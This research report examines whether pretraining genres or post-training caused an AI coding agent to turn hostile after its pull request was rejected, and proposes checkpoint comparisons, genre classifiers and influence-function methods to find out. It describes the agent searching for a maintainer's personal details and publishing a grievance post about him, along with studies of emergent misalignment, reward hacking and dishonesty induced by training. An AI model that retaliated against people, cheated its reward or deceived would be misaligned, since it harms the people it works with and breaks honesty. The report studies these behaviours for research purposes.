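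That second category, however, is broader than hostility. It includes anger, sarcasm and insulting the user back, but also despair and repeated apologies. One model trained on everyday questions, for example, reacted to criticism by apologizing over and over. We therefore can't tell how many of the 1,279 datasets in this category make a model angry.

People are poor at spotting these effects in advance. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers who read samples of the data correctly picked a behavior it would cause, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effects also carry over between models. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested.

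Because the researchers searched specifically for such data, their collection shows that it exists, but not how often developers train on it by accident. The effects are often modest, and some disappear when the researchers repeat the training. All the tests are single exchanges without tools. Still, Ye and colleagues mention one case from a commercial model, in which a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest.

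### Why pretraining may still matter

These findings don't rule out pretraining as a cause, because later training may bring out a persona that pretraining already supplied. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues make this argument for emergent misalignment. A model trained on text about many kinds of people can represent a malicious or reckless one. Such a character is more likely to give bad medical advice, so training on a dataset of bad medical advice can lower the loss by strengthening that character, which also brings out its other habits.

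To look for such characters, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed some of its pretraining data. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Other influential features responded to sarcastic advice, conflict in fan fiction and scathing reviews. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination.

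The steering experiments are good evidence that the features affect behavior. The evidence linking the features to particular genres is weaker. A feature that responds to villains' speeches might have formed without them, and the experiments did not test this by retraining the model without the speeches.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that evil responses were concentrated in prompts that the model had represented as similar to the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning began. They argue that if fine-tuning had switched the model to an evil character, the evil would have appeared everywhere. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data and how evil the responses were was −0.73. Models that had been told to act evil showed no such pattern.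 Rewriting the fine-tuning data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average even though the content stayed the same.

This is a serious problem for the idea of a complete change of character, but less of a problem for the broader claim that earlier training matters. Li and colleagues' predictor comes from the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that internal activity in both the pretrained model and the ordinary instruction-following model could predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. So the earlier stages affect the result on either account, though neither study identifies a responsible genre of text.

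Studies of reward hacking give another reason to suspect text from earlier in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the wider misalignment through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny confirmed this in their own setup, but Golechha and colleagues found no benefit in another replication. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer seems to imply that it is a bad character. Jose and Stastny conclude that the model had associated cheating with misalignment before reinforcement learning started. If that association came from pretraining, the relevant text might be discussions of cheating AI systems, and forum fights might be irrelevant. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that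 discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can make a model cheat either more or less.

### Comparing checkpoints

Anthropic also had to ask which training stage was responsible when it investigated blackmail by its Claude models. For hostility toward someone who rejects an agent's work, three comparisons would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The one that takes the least compute requires no new training.

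The researcher runs the base model and a copy saved after each later training stage through the same rejection scenario and records how often each one turns hostile. If the project used midtraining, a copy from just before it is also useful.

A base model can't reliably operate tools or follow a conversation. One solution is to write out an agent's session as plain text, stop just after the refusal, and have every checkpoint continue it. A base model will treat this text as a document, so if it looks like a forum thread, the model may write a forum fight that it would not write after a neutral log. The researcher should therefore use several formats, and also test the later checkpoints in their normal chat format. The researcher should also count incoherent continuations separately, because otherwise a model that only got better at writing could appear to have become more hostile.

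Measuring only one rate for each checkpoint can also hide a change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late reinforcement learning checkpoints from the line of models that led to OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained some copies of each checkpoint to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and others to believe the opposite. The choice of belief had only a small effect on how often the early checkpoint lied, but a much larger effect on the late one. In the rejection scenario, a researcher could similarly vary whether an attack might get the code accepted.

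If the base model shows no hostility and hostility first appears after reinforcement learning, that stage contributed to it. The model may have learned hostility from its rewards, or the rewards may have brought out a persona it learned in pretraining. Only changing the pretraining corpus can distinguish these explanations.

**2. Researchers can give identical post-training to base models with different pretraining corpora.** Ideally, one corpus contains the suspect genre and the other has neutral text in its place. Some families of small models, including the OLMo models that Tang and colleagues used, already differ in their pretraining data, but in far more than one genre.

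Testing only the final models can hide the effects of earlier training, as an experiment that varied an intermediate stage shows. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave some copies of the open model gpt-oss-20b extra training in good character, then rewarded all the copies for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. After 60 steps, the original model answered 82% of such requests harmfully and the character-trained copies 60%, but by 120 steps the rates were about the same. Their reasoning still differed. The character-trained copies argued that their rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

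Jose and Stastny found a lasting difference, but it was an increase in misalignment. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as good behavior. These models endorsed this view when asked, but after learning to cheat they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. A text's effect on what a model says can therefore be a poor guide to how the text will influence later training.

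Two models can learn from different data even when their post-training uses the same tasks, grader and number of steps. Researchers can give both models the same example conversations, but in reinforcement learning each model generates its own attempts. If one base model produces insults more often, a grader that mistakenly rewards some insults will have more of them to reward.

**3. Varying one post-training dataset at a time.** Starting from the same base model, the researcher replaces one component, such as the tool-use records or a set of coding environments, and keeps the rest unchanged. The replacement should match the original in size, format and response length. For coding environments, a natural control is the same set with the loopholes closed, which Jose and Stastny used. To check for subliminal learning, the researcher can have a different model answer the same questions, preferably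 one with different starting weights.

Each version needs several training runs, because five runs of the same procedure produced the range of 0.25 to 0.36 above. Changing one dataset at a time can also miss cases where two datasets cause hostility only in combination, or where either one is enough to cause it.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The base model is hostile and the rate hardly changes later | Training before post-training is enough to cause the hostility, but the genre is still unknown |
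| Hostility appears after a later stage, with or without the suspect genre in the corpus | The later stage is a cause and the genre contributes little |
| Hostility appears after a later stage, but only with the genre in the corpus | Both are causes, as the persona account predicts |
| The genre affects the base model but not the finished agent | Later training removes the genre's effect |
| Having another model write the same answers removes the hostility | The original teacher may have passed on the trait |

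When both stages are causes, asking what share of the hostility came from pretraining has no single answer. Extend the earlier notation so that $H(D, T)$ also depends on the later training $T$, and let $T_0$ be the same training without one suspect dataset. Suppose that an experiment gave

$$H(D,T)=30\%, \quad H(D\setminus G,T)=10\%, \quad H(D,T_0)=H(D\setminus G,T_0)=2\%.$$

Removing the genre would then prevent two thirds of the hostility, and removing the post-training dataset would prevent more than nine tenths. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the hostility occurs only when both causes are present. Measuring all four rates takes two pretraining runs and four rounds of post-training, not counting repeats.

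## Finding hostile genres in a training corpus

To pretrain a model without a suspect genre, a researcher first has to find the documents in that genre. A corpus can contain billions of documents, so the researcher must rely on any labels that came with the data and use classifiers for the rest.

### Source labels

Some developers assemble part of their corpus from named sources, which makes the forum text easy to count. *OLMo* (2024) lists 80 billion tokens of Reddit and 2,180 billion tokens of web pages in Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. *StarCoder* (2023) and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describe open programming models whose training data includes GitHub issues. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues trained a model called Comma on a trillion tokens of openly licensed text, about a fifth of it from technical discussions (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025).

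| Training data | Labeled source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Reddit | 80 billion tokens | About 3% |
| StarCoder | GitHub issues | 54.4 GB | 7.1% |
| StarCoder 2 (largest model) | GitHub issues | 11.1 billion tokens | 1.2% |
| StarCoder 2 (largest model) | GitHub pull requests | 19.5 billion tokens | 2.1% |
| StarCoder 2 (largest model) | Stack Overflow | 10.3 billion tokens | 1.1% |
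| Comma | GitHub issues and pull requests | 60.6 billion tokens | 6.1% |
| Comma | Stack Exchange | 134.6 billion tokens | 13.5% |
| Comma | Ubuntu chat logs | 7.9 billion tokens | 0.8% |

The Comma figures include repetition, since the developers used each of these three sources six times.

A label doesn't show which conversations remain after filtering. StarCoder 2's developers removed pull requests that nobody had approved or merged, so that part of their data leaves out refused contributions, the situation that provoked the matplotlib agent. Kandpal and colleagues kept refused pull requests, and their record of GitHub activity doesn't include edits, so a comment that its author later softened appears in its original form. But they also ran the GitHub threads and chat logs through two toxicity classifiers, and left both sources out of the last stage of training.

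Labels can also become vaguer as developers reuse each other's data. The StarCoder dataset contains 54 GB of GitHub issues, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that used a subset of it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 83 billion tokens from a filtered version of StarCoder under the heading "code". That label doesn't show whether the data includes issue threads, so anyone looking for them has to check the files.

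The leading laboratories do not publish their corpora. Even developers who release a model's weights often keep its pretraining data private, as *OLMo* points out. Copyright is one reason, and Kandpal and colleagues note that it led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier open corpus. Researchers who want to explain a commercial agent's hostility therefore have to use open corpora as stand-ins.

### Classifying pages by format

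In most open corpora, most of the text comes from a general web crawl and is labeled only "web pages". *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources in the pretraining data of the OLMo 2 models, and none of them is a forum, a chat archive or an issue tracker. Any forum quarrels that OLMo 2 learned from in pretraining were probably among the web pages.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built a tool called WebOrganizer to sort such pages. It assigns each page one of 24 topics and, separately, one of 24 formats, which are close to what this report calls genres. They had a large language model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, label about 100,000 pages. Labeling a whole corpus this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a classifier with 140 million parameters, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on the labels from the 405-billion-parameter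 model. They then ran the classifier on 200 billion tokens of web text.

Personal blogs made up 22.9% of that corpus, comment sections 8.3%, creative writing 1.9% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. "Comment section" includes discussion forums such as Reddit, because language models had trouble telling the two apart. Callout posts would mostly count as personal blogs, a category that also includes a great deal of harmless text. There is no category for issue trackers, so the classifier would have to put an issue thread under comment sections, question-and-answer forums or something else. There may be few issue threads to classify, since some developers exclude GitHub's pages from their web crawl because they add GitHub data separately.

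The format classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of pages overall and 80.5% in its worst category, counting only the pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident (about four fifths of them). The classifier is accurate enough to estimate how common a format is, but using it to delete a format would leave some of that format behind and remove other text by mistake.

When Wettig and colleagues had an algorithm group similar documents instead of sorting them into predefined categories, the groups followed topic much more closely than format, even with 576 groups. Such an algorithm would probably group a fight about a Python library with the library's documentation, not with fights about other things.

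Quality filters also change how much of each genre a model is trained on. One widely used filter favors text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. It raised comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4% of the selected text and creative writing from 1.9% to 5.4%. Another, which selects educational pages, cut comment sections to 4.4%. Two models could therefore be trained on very different amounts of comment-section text even if their data came from the same crawl.

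### How common toxic threads are on GitHub

Format labels don't separate quarrels from friendly discussions. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) collected 124,757 issue and pull request conversations from 340 GitHub repositories, covering January 2024 to January 2025, and found that 946 (0.76%) were toxic. They define a toxic conversation as one with rude, dismissive, mocking or otherwise hostile language that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. Harsh criticism of code doesn't count if it stays professional.

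The researchers had Ministral, a language model with 14 billion parameters, label each conversation as toxic or not and score it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as hostility toward a person, escalation and signs of agreement. A second, much simpler model, trained on 898 conversations that people had already labeled, used the eight scores to predict which of Ministral's labels were likely to be wrong. Two of the researchers then read the 1,874 conversations it flagged, 1.5% of the total, and changed 169 labels. In 155 of those cases, Ministral had missed a toxic conversation.

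To see what this process overlooked, they also checked 5,000 conversations that the second model had not flagged, and found 11 errors. They estimate that 99.9% of all their labels are correct, but even a small error rate matters when toxic conversations are this rare. Ministral had labeled 4,800 of the sampled conversations harmless, and 4 of those were toxic. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 100 toxic conversations beyond the 946 they counted, or about 260 at the upper end of their confidence interval. Three of the four missed conversations involved an issue or pull request that was closed without resolving the disagreement. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if the pattern holds, the dataset would disproportionately miss conversations that matter for studying how contributors react to rejection.

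Toxicity was about five times as common in pull requests that maintainers did not accept (1.19%) as in those they accepted (0.23%). This somewhat supports the idea that an agent that turns hostile after a rejection is continuing a scene familiar from its training data. But almost 99% of the unaccepted requests had no toxic conversation. A model that reproduced these frequencies would rarely start a fight after a rejection, so something else in the prompt, such as a combative personality file, would have to make a fight more likely.

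The study also labels whole conversations, so the higher rate doesn't show that the rejected contributor was the hostile one. Of the sixteen people who each took part in at least ten toxic conversations, fifteen were project administrators, and all sixteen had written toxic comments. In this data, the hostile comments may often come from the person closing the request.

Longer threads were toxic more often, but the link is weak. Toxic conversations had a median of four comments and non-toxic ones had three, whereas an earlier study of 898 conversations found medians of eleven and six. The repositories were all popular, and each had either a code of conduct or at least one locked conversation, so the rate of toxicity could be different in small or unmoderated projects.

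### Toxicity is a poor proxy for grievance

Even a perfect toxicity classifier could miss much of the relevant text. The matplotlib post is a grievance, but it contains almost no abusive language, because people can write grievances in measured prose. A heated technical thread can also be full of swearing and sarcasm without anyone claiming to have been wronged. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, a maintainer tells a user to shut up and install Windows 10, which is abusive but isn't a grievance. Their method also ignores external links, and the agent posted its attack in the matplotlib thread as a link.

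Automatic detectors have trouble even with toxicity. Rahman and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on the 898 conversations that people had labeled. It missed half of the toxic ones but wrongly flagged none of the others. ToxiShield, a detector designed for software discussions, often wrongly flagged isolated expressions of frustration. On the 5,000 checked conversations, its F1 score for toxic cases was 0.148, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.972 for the automated part of Rahman and colleagues' own method. That comparison favors their method because the sample contained only conversations that the method had already classified as easy to label.

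Developers who filter a corpus for toxicity may therefore remove the swearing and leave the callout posts. To find grievances, a classifier would need to look for features like these:

| Feature | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Injury | An event that the writer says harmed them or their group, such as a rejection or a ban |
| Wrongdoer | An identifiable person or organization that the writer blames |
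| Unfairness | A claim that the treatment broke a rule or that the writer didn't deserve it |
| Motive | A hidden reason for the treatment, such as envy or prejudice |
| Record | Past behavior of the wrongdoer that the writer presents as evidence |
| Audience | An appeal to readers to judge or to take sides |
| Outcome | What happens next, such as an apology, a reversal or a ban |

The first three features define a grievance, and the next three help separate a callout post from an ordinary complaint. The outcome is worth recording because a model might learn different things from threads where public shaming works and threads where it gets the writer banned. It also matters whether the writer is the injured party, because court judgments and news reports describe many injuries and wrongdoers but are not written by the people injured. Of Rahman and colleagues' eight scores, the closest match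 is the one for comments that point out bad behavior, such as "that's rude".

The classifier must also recognize a wrongdoer whose name is missing. The StarCoder 2 developers replaced conversation participants' usernames with numbered placeholders, and the dataset used to train the first StarCoder also has names removed. A classifier that looked for personal names would find few grievances in either dataset.

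WebOrganizer's method would be a reasonable way to build such a classifier, with people checking a sample of the large model's labels. The classifier would need a very low false positive rate. Suppose 1 document in 200 is a grievance, and the classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everything else. In 100,000 documents, it would flag 450 grievances and 1,990 other documents. An experiment that deleted every flagged document would therefore mostly test the effect of removing text that isn't grievances.

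### How much hostile issue text a model sees

The GitHub study makes it possible to estimate the dose. Suppose that issue threads make up 1% of a corpus of 500 billion tokens, and that 0.76% of their text is in toxic threads. Then the corpus contains

$$500 \text{ billion} \times 0.01 \times 0.0076 = 38 \text{ million}$$

tokens of toxic threads, or about one token in 13,000. In their main retraining experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of one-sided text about AI, some 130 times as much.

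The 1% is an assumption that published shares can replace. Using StarCoder 2's 1.2% share for issues raises the dose to 46 million tokens. With Comma's 6.1% share for issues and pull requests combined, the dose is about 230 million tokens, still 22 times less than the added AI text.

The 0.76% is also uncertain because it is a share of conversations, not tokens. If toxic threads were twice as long as others on average, their share of tokens would be about double that. But most of the words in a toxic thread are not hostile, and some developers have already filtered out some of the toxicity. None of these figures includes polite grievances, whose frequency nobody has measured.

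Ordinary comment sections probably supply more hostile text than issue trackers do. Comment sections that make up 8.3% of a 500-billion-token corpus would contribute about 315 million tokens of toxic threads if they were toxic at the same rate as GitHub. The true figure could be higher, because GitHub conversations are mostly about work.

Retraining experiments that add hostile issue threads should test a dose close to 38 million tokens, not only one in the billions, to learn whether the threads in an ordinary corpus are enough to produce hostile behavior.

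### What a text match proves

Researchers can also take something an agent wrote and search a corpus for the same words. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. The engine can count a phrase in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It can also retrieve documents that contain several phrases, so a researcher could search the Dolma corpus for pages that mention both "gatekeeping" and "pull request". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a more compact index to make 46 terabytes of internet text searchable through a public website.

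OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to answers from the OLMo models, whose full training data is public. The program finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and don't cross the end of a sentence. It keeps those made of the least common words, about 23 stretches for a typical answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the whole conversation. The process takes about 4.5 seconds and searches 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training.

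Exact matching works badly for a genre because documents in a genre share structure more than sentences. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. Renaming the variables in a snippet interrupted the match at each new name, which left OLMoTrace with short fragments that occur in many documents, and it no longer ranked the true source first. A callout post that follows a familiar pattern but attacks a new person over a new project would also match only in short, common fragments. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw anything similar.

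A match can also mislead, because the model may have learned the phrase from some other page that contains it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found them in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The stock phrases in an angry blog post are at least as common as that one. A useful control would be to have the same model write a polite reply to the same refusal and trace both texts. If the polite reply matched just as many forum arguments, the matches would not be evidence of where the hostility came from.

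Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of a model's answer. A match proves at most that the model could have seen those words during training, and only if the match is in the model's own training data.

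## How influence functions score training documents

An influence function estimates how much a training document affected the model, which a text match does not. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s for much smaller models, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

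### Deriving the formula

The calculation needs a number $f(\theta)$ that stands for the behavior, where $\theta$ is the list of all the model's weights. For a reply that an agent wrote, Grosse and colleagues would use the log-probability that the model assigns to the reply given the prompt.

Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the $N$ training documents as small as possible:

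$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let training settle at its new minimum, $\theta(\epsilon)$. The slope of the total loss is zero at a minimum, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_i, \theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which a quantity changes as that weight increases. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how the weights start to move:

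$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ turns the movement of the weights into a change in the behavior, which gives the influence score:

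$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Extra training on the document pushes the weights in the direction $-\nabla L(z)$. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ adjusts this push to account for the other documents, shrinking it in directions where a small step would make the model much worse at predicting them and enlarging it where they hardly constrain the weights. The dot product with $\nabla f$ then measures how much the adjusted push would make the reply more or less likely. A positive score therefore means that more weight on this document would have made the reply more likely. Each document has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so removing it means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, which changes $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/N$.

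### An example with four numbers

Take a model with a single weight $\theta$, which it fits to the data 0, 0, 4, 4 by squared error, $(\theta - z)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 2. Let $f$ be the fit itself, so that $\nabla f = 1$. The second derivative of the loss is 2, and the gradient of the loss on a data point of 4 is $2(2-4) = -4$. The score of that point is

$$I_f = -1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-4) = 2,$$

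so the formula predicts that removing one 4 will move the fit by $-2/4 = -0.5$. In fact the mean of 0, 0 and 4 is 1.33, a change of −0.67.

The estimate is much less accurate for removing both 4s. Adding their scores predicts a change of −1, but the remaining data are 0 and 0, so the fit falls by 2. The sum misses half of the effect because it uses the curvature of the full dataset for both removals. After the first 4 is removed, the fit depends on fewer points, so removing the second changes it more.

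*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) studies a correction called the one-step Newton approximation, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed group. The correction is exact for squared error. The two 4s have a combined gradient of −8 and the two remaining points have a combined second derivative of 4, which gives $-8/4 = -2$. The correction takes a lot of computation because every group needs its own Hessian.

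For a mean, when the removed points all have the same value, the true effect is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the estimate, where $\alpha$ is the share of the data removed. The estimate is therefore only 1% too small when a genre making up 1% of the data is removed. But issue threads could be 1% of a corpus and still be most of the text in which a rejected contributor answers a maintainer. For the weights that govern such replies, removing the threads may be more like removing a large share of the data than removing 1% of it. Koh and colleagues found that summed scores in simple classifiers ranked groups well but usually understated their effects, though they also constructed cases where neither pattern holds. A genre's summed score is therefore better for deciding which genre to test first than for predicting how much hostility would disappear without it.

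### From the formula to a language model

The derivation's assumptions don't hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation to $H$ that never has negative curvature, and the damping term $\lambda I$ adds a little curvature in every direction.

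With this substitution, the score estimates what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on the document while staying close to its current weights and its current predictions on other text. That isn't quite the same as estimating what the model would be like if it had never seen the document.

The other obstacle is size. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries. Researchers have several ways around this.

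**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian and scores a document by the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the behavior, or by the cosine of the angle between them, with the sign chosen so that a helpful document scores positive. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, say it requires by far the least computation of the three methods they compare, since it needs one compressed gradient per document and no fitting. The method treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, so a few weights with very large gradients can dominate the score. An older version, TracIn, adds up the dot products at several points during training, so it can detect text that mattered early in training.

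**EK-FAC**, the method that Grosse and colleagues scaled up, approximates the curvature in three steps. First, it ignores interactions between layers, which splits the curvature matrix into one block per layer. Second, it simplifies each block. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so it can build the block from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full block would have 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two small matrices have 285 million in total. Third, it measures the curvature again along the main directions of those matrices, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which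 move information between tokens.

EK-FAC makes the inverse quick to compute, but computing the gradients of every document in a corpus still takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One is to use a keyword search to choose 10,000 candidate documents for each query. This would work poorly for comparing genres, because a search for the words of a hostile pull request comment would find issue threads and leave out most fiction before the scoring began. The other, which is better here, is to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then score the documents against all of them in one pass.

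Software has also reduced the computing resources needed. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that runs EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 chips. The library can store a gradient as each token's inputs and output gradients, without multiplying them together. For a 512-token document and the layer described above, this means storing about 10 million numbers instead of 67 million, with no change to the score. For documents longer than about 3,300 tokens, the multiplied-out gradient is smaller.

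**TrackStar** makes each gradient small enough to store permanently. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compute

$$g(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \frac{g(z)\cdot g(q)}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(q)\rVert},$$

where $q$ is the query. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ scales each weight's gradient by its typical size, which the training software already tracks. $P$ is a random projection that compresses billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving angles. $R$ stands in for the Hessian, and comes from the compressed gradients of both the training documents and the queries. The final division gives every gradient the same length. Without it, long irrelevant documents often came out on top.

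Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages in a 160-billion-token corpus for a model with 8 billion parameters. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, but the researchers could reuse them for every new query. TrackStar's scores are cosines, which can rank documents but don't measure how much removing a document would change the model, because dividing out a gradient's length discards that information.

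Chang and colleagues include the queries in the matrix $R$ to reduce the weight of whatever all the queries share, such as a question template. In a study where every query is a hostile reply, this correction could also suppress hostility. Estimating the query part of $R$ from civil replies in the same scenes should avoid the problem.

**MAGIC** (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the entire training run instead of approximating the Hessian. It treats the run as one long calculation that starts with a weight for each document and ends with $f$. Working backwards from the last training step, the algorithm reloads the model's saved state, works out how the documents in that step affected $f$, and passes the result to the step before. This produces a metagradient, a list of the exact rates at which $f$ changes with each document's weight. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient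 Descent* (2025) introduced the underlying algorithm and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 chip-hours to train one base model, so tracing a single hostile reply would take 60,000 to 100,000. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the metagradients of many queries together, which would help a study with hundreds of scenes. MAGIC also requires a training run that researchers can repeat exactly, with the same starting weights and data order. The run must be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights don't cause large changes in the metagradient, and many standard training recipes are not. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the documents in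 those steps get no score.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), whose open-source library *Bergson* includes all these methods, recommend the one closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. They also offer SOURCE, a compromise that divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. Both SOURCE and MAGIC need checkpoints saved during training, so if a developer released only a model's final weights, researchers can use these two methods only on fine-tuning they run themselves.

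| Method | How it handles curvature | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it | One gradient per document | The loss curves equally in all directions |
| EK-FAC | Approximates one block per layer | Fitting the blocks, then a pass through the documents for each batch of queries | Layers don't interact, and a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients |
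| TrackStar | Estimates it from compressed gradients | A pass through the documents and a very large store, which later queries reuse | Compression keeps the relevant information, and only a gradient's direction matters |
| MAGIC | Follows the training run | Three to five training runs per query | Training is smooth and exactly repeatable |

Even MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative, doesn't solve the problem of the two 4s. It gives each point in that example a score of −0.5 and then adds the scores, as the other methods do. The example doesn't show how well the scores match real retraining in large models.

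### Asking about hostility

The choice of $f$ largely determines which documents score highly. If $f$ is the log-probability of the matplotlib agent's post, a plotting manual may score highly because it makes words like "matplotlib" more predictable. Any document in the dramatic style of AI-written blogs might also score highly.

A better query compares two replies to the same scene:

$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{hostile reply} \mid \text{scene}) - \log p(\text{civil reply} \mid \text{scene}).$$

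Because the influence formula is linear in $\nabla f$, a document's score is now its score for the hostile reply minus its score for the civil one. A plotting manual that helps both replies equally gets a score of zero. Sindlinger and colleagues use this kind of contrast with sentence pairs such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself". For two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, scoring the correct sentence alone wasn't enough to find the relevant training text.

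The two replies should differ as little as possible except in hostility. For example, one might end "you closed this because you feel threatened" and the other "you closed this because beginners need the practice". They should have the same length, format and technical content. If a researcher compares an angry essay with a one-line thank-you, the scores will partly reflect which documents taught the model to write essays. Even a carefully matched pair has its own wording, so researchers should write many pairs and average their gradients. Different pairs can also separate the kinds of hostility in the scoring guide. For instance, comparing a polite complaint that blames a named maintainer with a polite acceptance isolates grievance from insult.

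If TrackStar normalizes the hostile and civil gradients separately before comparing them with a document, their shared subject matter cancels only when the two gradients had the same length beforehand. Subtracting one gradient from the other and then normalizing the difference avoids this problem.

The researcher must also decide how much of the reply to score. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and in a post of 1,100 words most of those tokens are not hostile. Scoring the whole reply is useful for finding the genre that supplied its structure. To study why the agent turned hostile, the researcher can give both replies the same opening and score only the words where they differ. This makes a cleaner contrast, but scores based on a few words may reflect a stock phrase more than a genre, so the researcher should check that the result holds across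 many versions of the turn.

Influence functions can also score individual tokens in a training document. In a long issue thread, these scores could help show whether the influence comes from the rejected contributor's comments or the maintainer's. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading such scores too closely. The update at one token depends on the surrounding text, and they could learn little from the sign of a single token's score. Adding up the scores within each person's comments is safer than interpreting single words.

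An agent's record raises a further difficulty, because it may contain dozens of steps, and much of the text comes from tools and other people. Only the text that the model wrote belongs in $f$, with everything else serving as context. If $a_k$ is what the model wrote at step $k$ and $h_k$ is the record up to that point, then

$$\log p(\text{record}) = \sum_k \log p(a_k \mid h_k),$$

counting only the model's own text. Scoring the whole sum would mostly trace routine commands. It is more informative to score the decisive steps separately, each against a civil alternative with the same history. In the matplotlib case, these would include searching for personal details about Shambaugh, writing the post, and linking to it in the thread. The search could trace to different text from the post, since looking someone up isn't hostile in itself.

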